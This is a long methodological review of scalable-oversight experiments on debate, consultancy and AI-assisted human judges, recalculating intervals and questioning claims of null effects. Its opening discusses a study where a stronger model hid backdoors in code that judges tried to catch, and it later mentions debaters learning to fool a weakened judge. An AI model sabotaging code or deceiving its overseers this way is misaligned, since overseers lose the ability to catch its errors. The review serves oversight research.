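Kraak and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and correctly report in their summary that more backdoors went uncaught with debate. Detection was 29 points lower with debate, with a rough interval from 7 to 52, which is fair evidence of a drop even from this small sample. But they interpret the drop as "communication enabling deception" and write that debate can empower a deceptive model when the gap in ability is large.

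The results for programs without backdoors suggest a simpler explanation, that debate made the judge less suspicious of all programs. Debate reduced the flag rate on clean programs by 36 percentage points, slightly more than on sabotaged ones. The solitary reviewer caught more backdoors because it flagged 71% of all programs. It was no more likely to flag a sabotaged program than a clean one, so random flagging at the same rate would have caught about as many.

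The post also compares the methods by F1 score, which combines the share of backdoors caught with the share of flags that were correct. Debate scored 45% and solitary review 56%. A reviewer who flagged every program without reading it would have scored 64%, so F1 mostly rewards flagging more programs here.

A better test is whether each method flagged sabotaged programs more often than clean ones. The difference was 5 points with debate (interval −17 to +28) and −1 point without it (interval −22 to +20). The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that either method could tell the two kinds of program apart, or that debate made the judge worse at it. It also can't show that the gap in ability was responsible, because the researchers used only one pair of models. They propose repeating the experiment with debaters of equal size, which would begin to test that explanation, though 34 sabotaged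 programs would again be enough to detect only a large difference.

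## Two studies of people checking answers with AI help

A chat with one AI assistant that is usually but not always right is a simpler form of help than a debate. Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people with such an assistant answered hard questions better than either the people or the model could alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed those conversations and ran two new experiments. They added further AI help to the assistant's, and report that the extra help gave no overall advantage.

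The 2022 gains are large enough to remain after very cautious allowances for the study's small size. The two later null results deserve different amounts of trust, because one is compatible with a benefit of 10 percentage points and the other rules out a benefit above about 1 point.

### Four people and a hundred questions

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of four-option questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists of exam questions, from high-school to professional level. The QuALITY questions were the same kind as in the debate studies, but here people could see the story for five minutes. Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant, asking it whatever they liked, and then a different 100 without it.

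| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People alone, votes combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |

The paper gives no intervals or significance tests for these accuracies. The same four people answered every question in a condition, and a hard question is hard for all of them, so the next table shows two extremes. In one, all 400 judgments are independent. In the other, all four people get each question right or all four get it wrong, so there are effectively only 100 judgments. The truth must be between the two.

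| Comparison | Difference | Interval if all judgments are independent | Interval if the four always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: people with the model minus people alone | +18.2 points | +12 to +25 | +5 to +31 |
| QuALITY: people with the model minus people alone | +28.2 points | +22 to +35 | +15 to +41 |
| MMLU: people with the model minus the best model score | +9.8 points | +6 to +14 | +1 to +18 |
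| QuALITY: people with the model minus the best model score | +9.9 points | +6 to +14 | +2 to +18 |

Every interval excludes zero, but none accounts for the possibility that four other people would have done worse, and four participants are too few to estimate that well. This is somewhat less of a concern because all four scored above 71% with the assistant, so each beat the model's best score.

The order of the questions is a smaller concern. People answered all the assisted questions before the unassisted ones, and Bowman and colleagues point out that any learning would therefore make the assistant look less useful. Tiredness or boredom would make it look more useful.

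One comparison in the same results is nonsignificant. When the researchers combined the four people's votes on MMLU, weighting them by confidence, accuracy rose from 66% without the assistant to 78% with it. With 100 questions in each condition, the interval for that gain runs from just below zero to +24 points. Unaided people who voted also did as well as the model at its best. Someone who considered voting the fair baseline could have reported the 12-point gain as no significant difference between groups with and without AI help on MMLU.

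### The two people left out

The published results cover eight of the ten participants. Without help, one person in each group scored far higher than the other four, 84% against 57% on MMLU and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. Both also beat the model. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because sandwiching requires judges who lack something the model can supply.

The researchers had a good reason for the exclusion, but they applied it after seeing the scores. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) tells researchers to preregister such exclusions, which means publishing the rule before they collect the data.

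With the two excluded strong performers counted, average unaided accuracy across all ten people would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. If those two gained nothing from the assistant, the average gain would fall from 18 to 15 points on MMLU and from 28 to 23 on QuALITY, which is still a large benefit. The assisted average's lead over the model would probably grow, because the two can score 84% and 89% alone.

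Bowman and colleagues call their results "an encouraging sign that scalable oversight will be tractable to study", and the data support this claim about research. They also write that the results do not justify relying on simple chat to oversee more capable systems, and give six reasons. One is that people were sometimes confidently wrong. On MMLU, the combined vote reached the highest confidence level on 84 questions and was right on 81% of them, so it made about 16 of its 22 mistakes at that level.

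The abstract's phrase for the lead over the model, "substantially outperform", is a little strong for a 10-point difference that could be as small as 1 or 2 points. An interval would have shown this.

### Longer chats went with wrong answers

Bowman and colleagues thought that people had done well partly by cross-examining the assistant. Recchia and colleagues suspected that people simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This strategy would do better than either the people or the model alone without anyone catching a mistake, but it would stop working once the model could answer every question the people could.

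Their evidence comes from the transcripts, in which people answering MMLU questions sent an average of 4.52 messages before a right answer and 5.60 before a wrong one (p = 0.013). Accuracy was highest when people sent none. Bowman's group also supplied transcripts from a replication with a stronger model, and these showed the same pattern more clearly (p < 0.001).

The association is well supported, but question difficulty could explain it. People ask more about hard questions and get more of them wrong. The pattern would look the same even if cross-examination had helped on every one of those questions. Also, pure deference takes only one message, while the average successful conversation took more than four.

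A rough calculation supports the suspicion better than the message counts do. Suppose people know a share k of the answers, guess the rest when alone, and defer to the model on the rest when they have it. Then

k = (u − g) / (1 − g)

accuracy with the model = k + (1 − k) × m

where u is people's unaided accuracy, g is the chance of guessing correctly, and m is the model's accuracy when asked directly. For MMLU, u is 57.2%, g is 25% and m is 57.2%. This gives k = 43% and a predicted accuracy of 75.6%. The observed accuracy was 75.4%.

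The match is this close partly by luck. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model is as accurate on the questions they don't know as on the others. The second assumption probably overstates the model's accuracy on the questions they don't know. But the calculation shows that deference alone could have produced about the whole gain on MMLU. Recchia and colleagues are suitably cautious in writing that the strategy "may explain some of the observed performance gains".

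### Whether the two tasks differed

On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no significant relationship between chat length and accuracy. They explain the contrast with MMLU by arguing that people had no time to read the stories, so answering from their own knowledge would not have helped. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer preprint, calls the relationship "task-dependent".

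Neither version tests whether the tasks differed, and a significant result on one task beside a nonsignificant one on the other does not establish it. The preprint does give the figures for a rough test. They are slopes from a logistic regression, which express how much the log-odds of a right answer change with each extra message. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)], so 50% corresponds to 0 and 75% to about 1.1.)

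| Data | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | −0.07 (p = 0.016) | −0.003 (p = 0.969) |
| Replication with a stronger model | −0.16 (p < 0.001) | −0.14 (p = 0.159) |

In the original data, the slopes look different. The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.03 and 0.08, so a test of the difference gives p ≈ 0.4. Comparing the average number of messages before right and wrong answers gives a p-value closer to 0.05. The original data suggest a difference between the tasks, but the strength of the evidence depends on the measure.

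The replication does not support the contrast. Its two slopes are almost identical, and they differ in significance because the QuALITY slope is much less precise. The length of people's chats about QuALITY varied by only about one message in the replication, compared with three or more on MMLU, so there was little variation for estimating the QuALITY slope. The interval for the difference between the slopes runs from about −0.23 to +0.19.

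The explanation for the supposed difference is also doubtful. Unaided people scored 48.6% on QuALITY, nearly twice what guessing would give, so they were finding some answers in five minutes. With the model's help, they could have accepted its answers to the other questions. The same formula as before predicts a score of 72.0% for that strategy, and the observed score was 76.8%. Real checking could explain more of this result than it could on MMLU, but the 5-point gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

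### Sixty-nine per cent, seventy-three per cent and the model's seventy-five

For their preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues wanted questions that people knew little about, so they chose contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each of the 192 online participants answered four two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The researchers selected the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four. Half of the participants also saw the model's arguments for both answers before chatting.

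| | Accuracy | 95% interval | p-value against the model's 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the arguments | 69% | 65% to 73% | 0.003 |
| People with the arguments | 73% | 69% to 77% | 0.37 |

The published paper summarises the experiment with these two comparisons. A reader could easily conclude from them that the arguments kept people from doing worse than the model, which would be a benefit. Recchia and colleagues instead describe a "failure to observe benefits". Neither conclusion follows, because both tests compare people's performance with the model's, and showing whether the arguments helped requires comparing people who had them with people who didn't.

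That comparison is 73% against 69%, a difference of 4 points. Based on the two intervals, the interval for the difference is roughly −2 to +10 points, with a p-value of about 0.2. The arguments may have had no effect, or they may have prevented up to a third of people's mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues come closest to testing this directly in the preprint. They had predicted that people who saw the arguments would improve more, but they report an effect on accuracy of −0.12 in log-odds (p = 0.43) and mark the prediction as unsupported. The negative sign is odd, since people who saw the arguments ended up more accurate.

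The figure seems to measure a difference that existed before anyone saw an argument. The statistical model included accuracy before and after the chat, and in such a model the coefficient for the group alone measures the difference between the groups at the start. People without the arguments were 56.2% accurate before the chat, and all participants together were 55% accurate, so the others must have started at about 53% or 54%. That gap is about −0.1 in log-odds, and with 384 answers in each group its p-value would be about 0.4, so both numbers fit the ones reported.

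The prediction was about the interaction, which is the difference between the two groups' improvements. Accuracy rose by about 13 points without the arguments and by about 19 or 20 with them. The difference is 6 or 7 points, with an interval of roughly −3 to +16 and a p-value of about 0.15. This is still nonsignificant, but the estimate is positive, unlike the −0.12, and the interval includes a large benefit.

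The researchers chose the sample size to give 85% power for comparing all participants with the model, not for comparing one group with the other. For the comparison between groups, the smallest effect they had an 80% chance of detecting was 8 or 9 points. They nonetheless dropped the opposing arguments, citing the lack of benefit, and tested something else in the main experiment. That may have been a sensible use of their money, but the data did not show that the arguments had failed.

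Other measures in the preprint suggest that "no overall advantage" averages effects in different directions. When the model's own answer was wrong, people who had seen the arguments were significantly more accurate (p < 0.001). However, their stated probabilities were worse, with a Brier score (the squared error of a probability forecast, where lower is better) of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for people without the arguments (p = 0.006). People without the arguments trusted the model more, which helped on the three questions in four that the model answered correctly. Someone who mainly wants reviewers to catch a model's errors would care most about the remaining questions. The accuracy result came from an exploratory analysis, so it still needs to be confirmed, but it is a reason to run a new experiment.

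The studies do differ clearly in how people with an assistant compared with the model asked directly. On MMLU in 2022, they scored 18 points above the model, whereas here they scored 4 points below it (71% against 75%, p = 0.007). The gap between those two results is more than four times its standard error, even assuming that the four people in the 2022 study always agreed. The gap may be because people here had little to add. Their unaided accuracy of 55% on two-option questions implies that they knew only about 10% of the answers. By the formula for deference, they would have scored about 77% if they had kept the answers they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. They scored lower, presumably because they sometimes overruled the model when it was right.

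### Sixteen hours of research per person

In the main experiment, which was far larger, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, at about 20 minutes per question, or some 16 hours per person. Participants first gave a probability for each of the two answers. They revised these probabilities after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then gave final probabilities after searching the web. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

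Half of the participants also received research guidance, a list of six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For a Lojban translation, one question was about the exact meaning of the word *klaku*. The researchers predicted that the participants with guidance would answer more questions correctly than those without it.

They preregistered that prediction and its test, and planned for 90% power to detect a gain of about 8 percentage points, or four more right answers out of 48. Accuracy was 73% with the guidance and 74% without it (p = 0.19).

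The paper gives the standard deviation of participants' scores in each group, 6 points with guidance and 4 without. With about 53 people per group, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(6²/53 + 4²/53) ≈ 1.0 point

so the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +1 points. The top of that range is half a question out of 48. A gain of 8 points is far outside it, and so is a gain of 2. This is an informative null, and the interval would have been a better summary of it than p = 0.19, which is almost the same as the p-value for the difference between 69% and 73% in the preliminary experiment.

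The calculation treats each person's score as one observation, so it accounts for each person giving 48 answers. It does not account for the choice of questions. Both groups answered the same questions, which removes most of the effect of question difficulty from the comparison, but guidance might work better on other questions.

The interval is less than half as wide as the researchers apparently expected, since 90% power to detect an 8-point difference requires a standard error of about 2.5. It is narrow because the participants' scores were so similar. If everyone had answered 48 unrelated questions with a 74% chance of success on each, luck alone would have given the scores a standard deviation of about 6 points. In the group without guidance, the standard deviation was 4. People must have been getting largely the same questions right, as happens when most of them accept the AI's answer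 most of the time, and accepting it every time would have scored 75%.

So the experiment gives a precise result for people inclined to trust the model, but better guidance might do more. Experts who examined the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong judged only 39% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. An overall gain of 1 point would also mean a 4-point gain on those 12 questions if nothing changed on the other 36. If the guidance also made people doubt GPT-4's right answers, the gain on the 12 it got wrong could be larger and still not appear in the total.

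The preprint describes a third group, who did the same research without seeing any AI answer. These ten people averaged 73%, and Recchia and colleagues call their accuracy "comparable" to the other groups' and their performance surprisingly strong. The same 73% is much less informative here, because the ten scores had a standard deviation of 12 points and the interval for the average runs from about 64% to 82%. Two of the ten beat all 106 people in the main experiment, and two did worse than 98% of those 106. The researchers had not randomly assigned these ten people and rightly label the comparison exploratory. It does not show that the AI's answers were no help.

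### One difference, with p-values of 0.09 and 0.010

Accuracy counts a 51% belief in the right answer the same as a 99% belief. The researchers therefore also measured how much each person's log-odds on the right answer rose from the first probability to the last. The average rise was 1.00 with guidance and 1.17 without it. The preregistered primary test of this difference gave a p-value of 0.09.

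A secondary analysis, also preregistered, used a mixed model (a regression that can account for differences between people and between questions). It estimated nearly the same difference, −0.16, but with p = 0.010. In that analysis, guidance made people improve significantly less.

The two p-values differ because the analyses handle variation between people differently. The primary test reduces each person to one number, their average rise, and checks whether the groups' averages differ by more than the ordinary variation between people would explain. The mixed model in Recchia and colleagues allows each person their own general level of accuracy, but assumes that everyone in a group would rise by the same amount apart from random noise. Some people learn more from the AI and from their searches than others, and ignoring this makes the thousands of individual answers look like more independent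 evidence than they are. Including a term for each participant does not remove this problem of judgments that share a judge.

The standard errors show the size of the problem. The primary test's standard error, calculated from the spread of the individual rises, is about 0.094, while the mixed model's is 0.060. The primary test is more trustworthy on this point, and its interval runs from about −0.36 to +0.02.

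Another model compared people's probabilities just before and just after their online research. The guided group's disadvantage was larger in this model, at −0.21 (p < 0.001). If this standard error is too small by the same factor, the corrected p-value is about 0.02. That is some evidence that the suggested questions made people's research less productive, which would fit the experts' low opinion of them.

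The disadvantage is slight in practical terms. The average final log-odds were 1.15 with guidance and 1.31 without it, or probabilities of about 76% and 79% on the right answer. Recchia and colleagues accurately describe this as "no advantage"; "no difference" would be a poor description because the results lean towards harm.

### A disadvantage that "disappeared"

The researchers recruited participants in two waves and analysed the waves separately and together. The intervals below are based on the differences implied by the p-values, because the published averages are rounded.

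| Participants | Accuracy with guidance | Accuracy without guidance | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 (67 people) | 72% | 74% | 0.027 | −5 to 0 points |
| Wave 2 (39 people) | 75% | 74% | 0.54 | −2 to +5 points |
| Both waves | 73% | 74% | 0.19 | −3 to +1 points |

Wave 1 also showed significant harm on both log-odds measures, while Wave 2 showed it on neither. In the preprint, Recchia and colleagues write that the disadvantage "disappeared" in Wave 2, and that changes to the procedure may have been responsible. Wave 2 participants earned a $15 bonus for each right answer and could stop early if further searching seemed pointless. The researchers add that Wave 2 had less statistical power, which is the more important part of the explanation.

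Testing the difference between the waves gives a p-value of about 0.1 for accuracy and about 0.15 for each of the other measures. The data are compatible with the same small harm in both waves, or with harm in the first and a benefit in the second. Even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to the bonus, because several instructions also changed and different people took part in each wave. The researchers had planned the two waves in advance but not the changes between them.

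The paper leads with the combined result, which the preregistered plan made the main one. Wave 1 alone would have made a more striking result, since AI guidance significantly harmed human judgment on all three measures in that wave. The discussion returns to Wave 1 in a sentence beginning "In fact", just after reporting no evidence of improvement, but doesn't mention there that Wave 2 leaned slightly the other way.

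### How far the nulls reach

The wording of the abstract improved between the two versions. The preprint reported "no overall advantage for the tested protocols" and moved directly to lessons for the field. The published abstract limits the null results to what the two experiments tried, and adds that they "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". Few papers on oversight put such a clear limit on their own null results where most readers will see it. The limit is also correct, because neither experiment tested a full debate, trained anyone to judge, or used questions with more than two possible answers.

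The preprint's abstract mentioned that opposing arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but the published abstract does not, and a reader of the published paper learns only that the arguments failed to help. The conclusion states that "two simple interventions fail to outperform open consultancy", the condition in which people had only the assistant and the answer it preferred. This claim is well supported for the research guidance, but for the opposing arguments it rests on an estimated gain of 4 points that could be as large as 10.

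"No evidence" is used in the same two ways. Recchia and colleagues write that they found no evidence that research guidance improved overall performance, and even a strict statistician could accept that, since the guided group did slightly worse. In the preprint they also write that there was "no evidence of benefit" to overall accuracy from the arguments, but there was a little evidence of benefit, though it was too weak to rely on.

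The abstract's main positive finding is that people in both groups grew more confident in the AI's answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong. The authors attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Several participants wrote that they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it. This isn't obviously biased if someone knows that the AI is usually right, and the experiment has no condition that would distinguish bias from reasonable trust after finding no contradiction. People also moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right (p < 0.001), so their research or their own judgment helped them at least somewhat to tell the difference.

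In the same analysis, the paper states that the two groups moved "equally" towards the AI's wrong answers, but it gives no interval for that comparison, which depends on just 12 questions. Overseers most need to know whether guidance helps when the AI is wrong. The narrow interval of −3 to +1 points does not show this, because it was calculated over all 48 questions.

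## Two studies with AI models as judges

AI models judge debates cheaply enough for researchers to collect thousands of verdicts. Carro and colleagues gathered 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models for a single paper. Two other studies, from 2024 and 2026, used only models as judges, and many of their comparisons are more precise than those in the human experiments. Even so, the researchers and their later readers turned several nonsignificant results into claims of no effect. The 2026 paper also contains an unusually careful statement of a null result in an appendix.

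### Many verdicts from few models

Extra questions reduce the uncertainty that comes from the luck of the draw in choosing questions. They do nothing about the choice of models. If the benefit of debate varies from model to model, the standard error of its average across models is

SE = √[ τ²/k + σ²/(kn) ]

where k is the number of models, n is the number of questions for each model, τ is the standard deviation of the true benefit between models, and σ is the standard deviation of the result on a single question. Suppose there are four models, τ is 8 points and σ is 50. With 100 questions per model, the standard error is 4.7 points. With 10,000 it is still 4.0, because only the second term has shrunk.

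This limit applies to claims about models in general. To test a claim about one named judge on one kind of question, adding more questions is enough.

A large total is also a poor guide to the size of any one comparison. Carro and colleagues write that debate reduces accuracy from 85.26% to 78.95% when Claude Sonnet 4 is the judge, with a p-value of 0.068. Those percentages are consistent with 162 and 150 right answers out of 190, or 81 and 75 out of 95. Taken at face value, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy of about −13 percentage points to just above zero. A drop is likely, but this one is nonsignificant by the 0.05 threshold the researchers use elsewhere.

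### Debate against a judge answering alone

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debate with consultancy and with direct answering, in which the judge gets no help. They drew 128 two-choice questions from each of nine collections and made about five million calls to models. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote all the arguments in the main experiment. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models, all long since superseded.

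In three collections, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. On these, debate beat direct answering for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. The other six collections are a harder test of debate because the judge had the same information as the debaters. Five contained only text, and the sixth included images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could process.

| Questions | Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
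|---|---|---|
| Text (640) | Gemma 7B | Worse |
| Text (640) | GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Text (640) | Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Text (640) | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |
| Text with images (128) | Gemini Pro 1.5 | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

The p-values come from a paired permutation test. In each of 10,000 shuffles, a computer randomly swaps or keeps the labels "debate" and "direct answer" separately for each question. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

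Kenton and colleagues consider two of the judges uninformative, Gemma 7B because it was probably too weak to learn from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 because it was no weaker than the debaters. They write that the remaining two "indicate either small or no benefit". Their chart has error bars for each accuracy, but they give no interval for the differences, so it is hard to tell how large any benefit could be.

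For a rough estimate, suppose debate changed whether the judge was right on a quarter of the 640 questions. The standard error of the difference would then be √(0.25/640), or about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5's p-value would correspond to a gain of about 4 points, and Gemini Pro 1.0's to a difference of about 3. If Gemini Pro 1.0 was also more accurate with debate, its confidence interval would run from about −1 to +7, and the two judges would have had nearly the same result, although only one was significant.

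On the 128 image questions, the same assumption gives a standard error of 4.4 points and a difference of about 7 points in either direction, which could be an important benefit or an important loss. Kenton and colleagues correctly say only that the difference was not statistically significant.

The evidence for the one significant gain isn't very strong either. Four judges answered the text questions, and a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons raises p from 0.037 to about 0.15.

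The researchers drew stronger conclusions from some of their other nonsignificant results. Shortening the exchange from three rounds to one had no significant effect, and they took this to suggest that more rounds do not help the judge. They also found no substantial loss of accuracy when debaters wrote a single draft instead of submitting the best of four, and called this "a mildly negative sign" for training models by debate. They did not give an interval for the difference with either conclusion.

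The conference version of the paper handles another comparison better. In the preprint, Kenton and colleagues reported "no significant difference" in accuracy between running each debate once and running it again with the answers in the opposite order. In the conference version, they explain instead that randomising the order gives the same result on average, with slightly more variance. That follows from the design, so it doesn't depend on a nonsignificant test.

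### From "mixed" to "null"

The abstract of the 2024 paper calls the comparison between debate and direct answering "mixed" where the judge had the same information as the debaters. In the conclusion, the researchers write that judges did "around the same" with debate as when answering directly. When they announced the paper online, they reported a "small or no advantage" without the p-values, which are in the paper. "Mixed" is the best of these descriptions, since debate did better with one judge and worse with two others.

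Some later authors kept that meaning. Carro and colleagues write that debate "does not consistently outperform" direct answering. Kenton and colleagues call the earlier findings "more mixed" in their 2026 study of debate training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites the 2024 study only for debate's advantage over consultancy and specifies that the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

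Other summaries omit part of the result. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers write that, without hidden information, debate "does not significantly outperform" asking the weak judge directly, but it did when the judge was GPT-3.5. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses "weak or null effects" to describe the same results, which were a significant gain, two losses and a nonsignificant difference of unstated size.

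### Five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge

That paper, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, appeared in May 2026 and tested a different form of debate. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. Another copy of the model, the critic, decides whether to agree with the solution. Both argue their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

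The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution with no critic. Open consultancy is a harder baseline to beat than ordinary consultancy.

They scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect",

F1 = 2T / (2T + M)

where T is the number of times the judge rightly gives that verdict and M is the judge's total number of mistakes. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 74 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 74%. Its F1 is 0.85 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43. The measure suits this experiment because one-sided advocacy tends to make judges accept everything.

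The table gives the lift, meaning macro-F1 with debate minus macro-F1 with open consultancy, in hundredths ("points").

| Debater and judge | Task | Lift from debate | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +10.5 to +17.8 | below 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +6.1 to +22.7 | below 0.001 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +6.2 to +25.8 | 0.003 |
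| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −0.9 to +3.7 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to +3.1 | 0.93 |

The researchers calculated the intervals with a paired bootstrap, which draws questions at random with replacement, recalculates the lift, and repeats this 10,000 times. The logic intervals are so wide because the logic comparisons use about 120 puzzles each, while the code comparisons use nearly 1,000 problems each.

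### What "no effect" leaves room for

The researchers write in the abstract that debate "produces null effects" on the last two pairings, and in the results section that it "has no effect" on them. But in an appendix on statistical methods, they say the two estimates are "not formally equivalent to zero".

The appendix gives each pairing's minimum detectable effect at 80% power, calculated as 2.8 (1.96 plus 0.84) times the standard error. The standard errors are about 1.17 points for gpt-oss and 1.66 for the smaller Qwen pairing, so the minimum detectable effects are about 3.3 and 4.6 points. The researchers therefore read the results as "no debate lift larger than ∼3–5pp" rather than as strict nulls.

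This is much better than "no effect" because it shows which effects the data make unlikely. Lifts of 14 points, like those in the other pairings, are far outside both intervals, so these nulls are fairly informative. But both intervals include a lift of 3 points, which the researchers treat as a real benefit elsewhere in the paper. When they gave the Qwen3.5-122B debates to a stronger judge, the lift was 3.3 points (p = 0.008), and they described it as "small but significant".

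The appendix wording could still be improved, because it relies on the minimum detectable effects, which give a different impression from the intervals. The gpt-oss pairing has the smaller minimum detectable effect, but its interval reaches higher, to 3.7 points, because its estimate is above zero. The smaller Qwen pairing has a minimum detectable effect of 4.6 points, but its interval ends at 3.1. The intervals directly support the wording "No lift above about 4 points on either pairing".

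### Rebuttals that "neither help nor hurt"

The researchers also removed the later speeches, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening. They conclude that rebuttals "neither help nor hurt". On the three pairings where debate helped, they call the macro-F1 scores with and without rebuttals "statistically indistinguishable", but they report no interval, p-value or minimum detectable effect for the difference. This claim therefore lacks the support that the appendix provides for the other null results.

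They do report how many verdicts changed. Each change is from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so if f of the n verdicts change, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √f / n.

| Debater and judge | Verdicts that rebuttals changed | Change in accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 36 of 976 | −0.8 points | −2.0 to +0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 120 | +0.8 points | −0.8 to +2.5 |
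| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 of 119 | +0.8 points | −3.5 to +5.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 63 of 982 | +1.1 points | −0.5 to +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 132 of 988 | +0.2 points | −2.1 to +2.5 |

On code, the intervals exclude changes of more than about 3 points in either direction, so the claim that rebuttals made little difference to accuracy is well supported. One more sentence in the paper could have shown this. The evidence from the logic puzzles is weaker, particularly for Opus.

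In the discussion, the researchers go further and write that rebuttals "did not change verdicts in either direction". That is wrong for the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B. Rebuttals changed 132 of its verdicts, 104 from rejecting the solution to accepting it and 28 the other way. A split this uneven would almost never happen by chance.

The effect does not show in the accuracy figure because two changes cancelled out. With rebuttals, the share of verdicts that wrongly accepted a solution rose from 11.1% to 14.9%, while the share that wrongly rejected one fell from 11.4% to 7.5%. The researchers argue that accepting wrong answers is the worse mistake when the verdicts serve as rewards in training, and by that standard rebuttals did some harm here.

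The paper limits its conclusion to judging finished answers and leaves open whether rebuttals are useful in training. There is some evidence that they are. In the debate-training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a model was quicker to learn how to fool a deliberately weakened judge, but an extra round of debate compensated for the weakness.

### Sorting five pairings into two groups

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal call the three pairings with significant lifts "responders" and the other two "non-responders". These groups do differ, even though sorting results by significance is often misleading. On code, the lift for the larger Qwen pairing exceeds the gpt-oss lift by 12.6 points, with a rough interval from +8 to +17. The paper does not report this comparison, although its contrast between the groups depends on it.

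The labels are less stable than the contrast suggests. The researchers reran only the judging on the same Qwen3.5-122B debates and consultancies, with a simpler prompt, a stronger judge, or both.

| Judge | Prompt | Lift from debate | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | +14.0 | +10.5 to +17.8 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | +7.3 | +4.5 to +10.3 | below 0.001 |
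| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | +3.3 | +0.8 to +5.8 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | +1.9 | −0.5 to +4.4 | 0.12 |

The last result is almost the same as the gpt-oss result (+1.4 points, p = 0.23), yet the Qwen debaters are in a "responder" pairing and gpt-oss is in a "non-responder" one. The lift shrank because the judges did better in consultancy, while debate scored between 0.833 and 0.847 in all four versions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, which lowered the smaller judge's consultancy score. The researchers disclose this and prefer 7.3 points as their estimate for the pairing.

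To explain the split, they propose that debate helps only when the critic offers a "usable advantage", meaning that the critic classifies solutions better than the unaided judge does and the judge checks the critic's claims.

Recalculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong verdicts, the critic's advantage in macro-F1 is about 19 points for the larger Qwen pairing, 16 for Gemini, 12 for Opus, 1 for the smaller Qwen pairing and −6 for gpt-oss. The researchers call the gpt-oss figure "slightly negative" and describe critic and judge as "within noise of each other". But with about 980 problems, a gap of 6 points is roughly three standard errors from zero, so the gpt-oss critic was clearly worse than its judge. That result fits the proposed explanation at least as well as a tie would.

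The critic's advantage separates the two groups, but it does not predict the size of the lift within them. Opus had the smallest advantage of the three successful pairings and the largest lift, although the intervals are wide enough that this could be chance. The researchers say their diagnosis relies on the rank order of the pairings. The rank correlation between advantage and lift is only about 0.6, and five unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, more than a third of the time. The ordinary correlation is about 0.9, but mostly because the pairings form two distant clusters.

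Advantage and lift are also related by construction, because the researchers calculate both by subtracting the same judge's score without a critic. Anything that lowers that score, such as the distrustful prompt, therefore raises both.

The data also cannot show that both parts of the condition are necessary. Both held in three pairings and neither held in two, so no pairing combined a superior critic with a judge who did not check, or a critic who was not superior with a judge who did. The evidence about checking comes from Claude Opus, which reviewed samples of the transcripts, and no human checked its labels. It found that checking by gpt-oss fell from 82% of correct verdicts in consultancy to 31% in debate, a drop too large for modest labelling errors to explain.

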